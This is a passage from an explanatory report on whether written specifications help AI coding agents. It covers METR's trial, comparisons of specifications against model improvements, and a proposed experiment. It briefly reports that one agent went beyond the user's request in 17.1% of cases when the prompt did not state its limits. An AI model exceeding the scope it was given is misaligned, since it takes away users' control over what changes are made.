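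Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin also tested whether extra automatic work after each feature is worthwhile. In 315 runs, agents built a small Python package feature by feature and then received an unexpected change request. Having an agent tidy the code after every feature used about twice as many paid credits as only building the features. The code became simpler, but later changes did not become cheaper. With Google's Gemini, agents completed the unexpected change in 8 of 21 runs after tidying, compared with 16 of 21 when a reviewing agent only read the code. These results suggest that a more expensive check isn't necessarily better, although the experiment used a single task and another project could give a different result.

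### METR's trial and later estimates

The best-known experiment on AI and programming speed is now mainly of historical interest. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* summarises the trial, which the research organisation METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

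A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers thought it had taken closer to 80. That gap is a reason to be cautious about the interviews too. People who say a specification saved them time may be right, but their impression is weak evidence unless somebody also measured the time.

The trial compared using AI with not using it, so it can't show whether closer oversight would have made the developers slower or faster. The developers also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from an assistant than newcomers would have. And they used the tools of early 2025, before coding agents could reliably take on a whole job. According to Dubach, METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the size of current gains. The 19% is therefore not an estimate for today's agents, and no equally clear figure has replaced it.

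Other research suggests that working faster can cause problems later. Dubach notes that DORA, a research programme on software teams, linked AI adoption to faster delivery and less stable software. Claudino and colleagues cite a study of projects that adopted Cursor, in which the gain in speed was temporary but the increases in complexity and code analyser warnings persisted. Neither finding shows that closer oversight would have prevented the problems, but both suggest that a comparison should continue after the first version is finished.

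### Three explanations for any benefit

Suppose the shop adopts specifications and its refund feature turns out better than the last feature it built. The agent may have used information in the specification, writing the specification may have helped the owner think more clearly, or the shop may have had a better model this time. These explanations lead to different advice. If most of the improvement came from the owner's clearer thinking, the owner could plan the feature carefully without maintaining a specification.

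There is good evidence that agents use what people tell them. In Li and colleagues' Upwork experiment, the same model did far better with the complete requirements. The improvement can't have come from a person thinking more clearly, because no person was working with the model. Abdo and Brom cite another experiment, which tested Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 on 76 paired scenarios. The agent never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what was and wasn't allowed, but it did in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed only that statement.

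Improving an existing specification can also help. *Spec-Driven Development* describes WiseSpec, a system that corrected the specifications agents received and raised their task resolution rate by 13.17% without changing the model or its tools.

Agents will even follow instructions that are wrong. Abdo and Brom also cite an experiment with 320 runs of two coding agents whose instruction files were out of date. Without a correction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the old instructions instead of the existing code. This supports the first explanation, but it also means an outdated specification can do harm.

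Two findings suggest that written instructions only partly determine how well an agent does. Tang and colleagues blamed more than a third of misalignment episodes on agents not following clear instructions. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite an experiment on context files, which give an agent general instructions about a project. Files written by an AI raised costs by 20% and 23% in two sets of tasks and did not significantly change the success rate. In one set, files written by developers did better than the AI's. Perhaps the developers included knowledge that the AI couldn't find in the code. If so, a shop owner's rule about vouchers would also be more useful than ten pages of an agent's own description of the shop.

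The evidence for clearer thinking is mostly self-reported. Some interviewees told Agarwal and colleagues that drafting a specification with an agent clarified what they wanted. The agent asked questions and wrote a draft, and reading it showed them what the agent had misunderstood and what they had not yet decided. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that most of the advantage over vibe coding may come from stating goals before handing over the work. If so, the planning modes in ordinary coding agents should help about as much. However, several people understood what they wanted only after building something, and some built a prototype before writing a specification.

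A related effect occurs inside the model. InfoQ describes an experiment in which AI models wrote single functions. They succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about unusual cases first without writing a specification. On these easy tasks, almost all of the specification's apparent benefit came from the extra reasoning.

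On the harder banking service, asking a weak model for a specification and code in a single prompt gave the same 23.8% pass rate as asking for code alone. The rate was 45% when the model wrote the specification first and then started afresh from that document. A specification may work better as a separate document, but the second method also gave the model another pass at the problem, and the difference was not statistically significant.

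Better models probably explain part of the improvement practitioners noticed. One interviewee attributed it largely to them, and most people adopted specifications while models were improving rapidly. InfoQ also found that specifications improved a weak model's result on the banking service by about 21 percentage points but a strong model's by only about 2, because the strong model already did well. That suggests specifications will help less with tasks that models learn to do reliably. They may remain just as useful for supplying facts that only the owner knows.

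### An experiment to separate them

Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether stating goals is what helps. People would work on the same tasks under three conditions, and the researchers would repeat the comparison with different versions of a model:

- The person writes a specification, and the agent receives it.
- The person writes a specification, but the agent does not receive it.
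- Nobody writes a specification.

The difference between the first two conditions would show what the agent gains from the document. The difference between the last two would show what the person gains from writing it. Suppose the success rates were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification supplied | 70% | 85% |
| Specification written but withheld | 62% | 82% |
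| No specification | 50% | 80% |

With the older model, writing the specification would raise the success rate by 12 percentage points, and giving it to the agent would add another 8. With the newer model, the gains would be 2 and 3 points. Switching to the newer model without any specification would add 30 points, more than the 20 the older model would gain from having one. A team that adopted specifications and the newer model at the same time would see its success rate rise from 50% to 85% and might credit the specifications with all 35 points.

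In such an experiment, people who have written a specification will use what they learned when they talk to the agent, even if the agent never sees the document. The researchers should allow this, because it is how clearer thinking reaches the agent, but they would have to prevent people from pasting in the text. The group without a specification should also get the same total time, or the comparison would partly measure extra effort. Since agents draft most specifications in practice, the researchers would need to decide whether correcting an agent's draft counts as writing one.

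A fourth condition would also help, in which the agent receives a specification that somebody else wrote. The person using the agent would then have the specification without having done the thinking behind it. A programmer who takes over the shop's code from a colleague is usually in this position.

The results from the three conditions cover only a single task, while some benefits may appear months later. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin cite a test in which agents did nearly 2,000 pairs of later maintenance tasks on top of either human-written or agent-written changes. The agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the tasks when the earlier changes were agent-written. That gap almost disappeared in a selected group of projects where the earlier changes had caused no failures. Catching a mistake before the next change may therefore be more valuable than it first appears, although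 the researchers did not test this by repairing the faulty projects.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend following teams over time to see whether any benefits last and which handovers go better with specifications. At the shop, the owner spends an hour writing down the voucher rule in the first week, but the person who gains most may be a programmer who changes the refund code a year later. An experiment that ends when the first version passes its tests would include the owner's hour but not the time the programmer saves.
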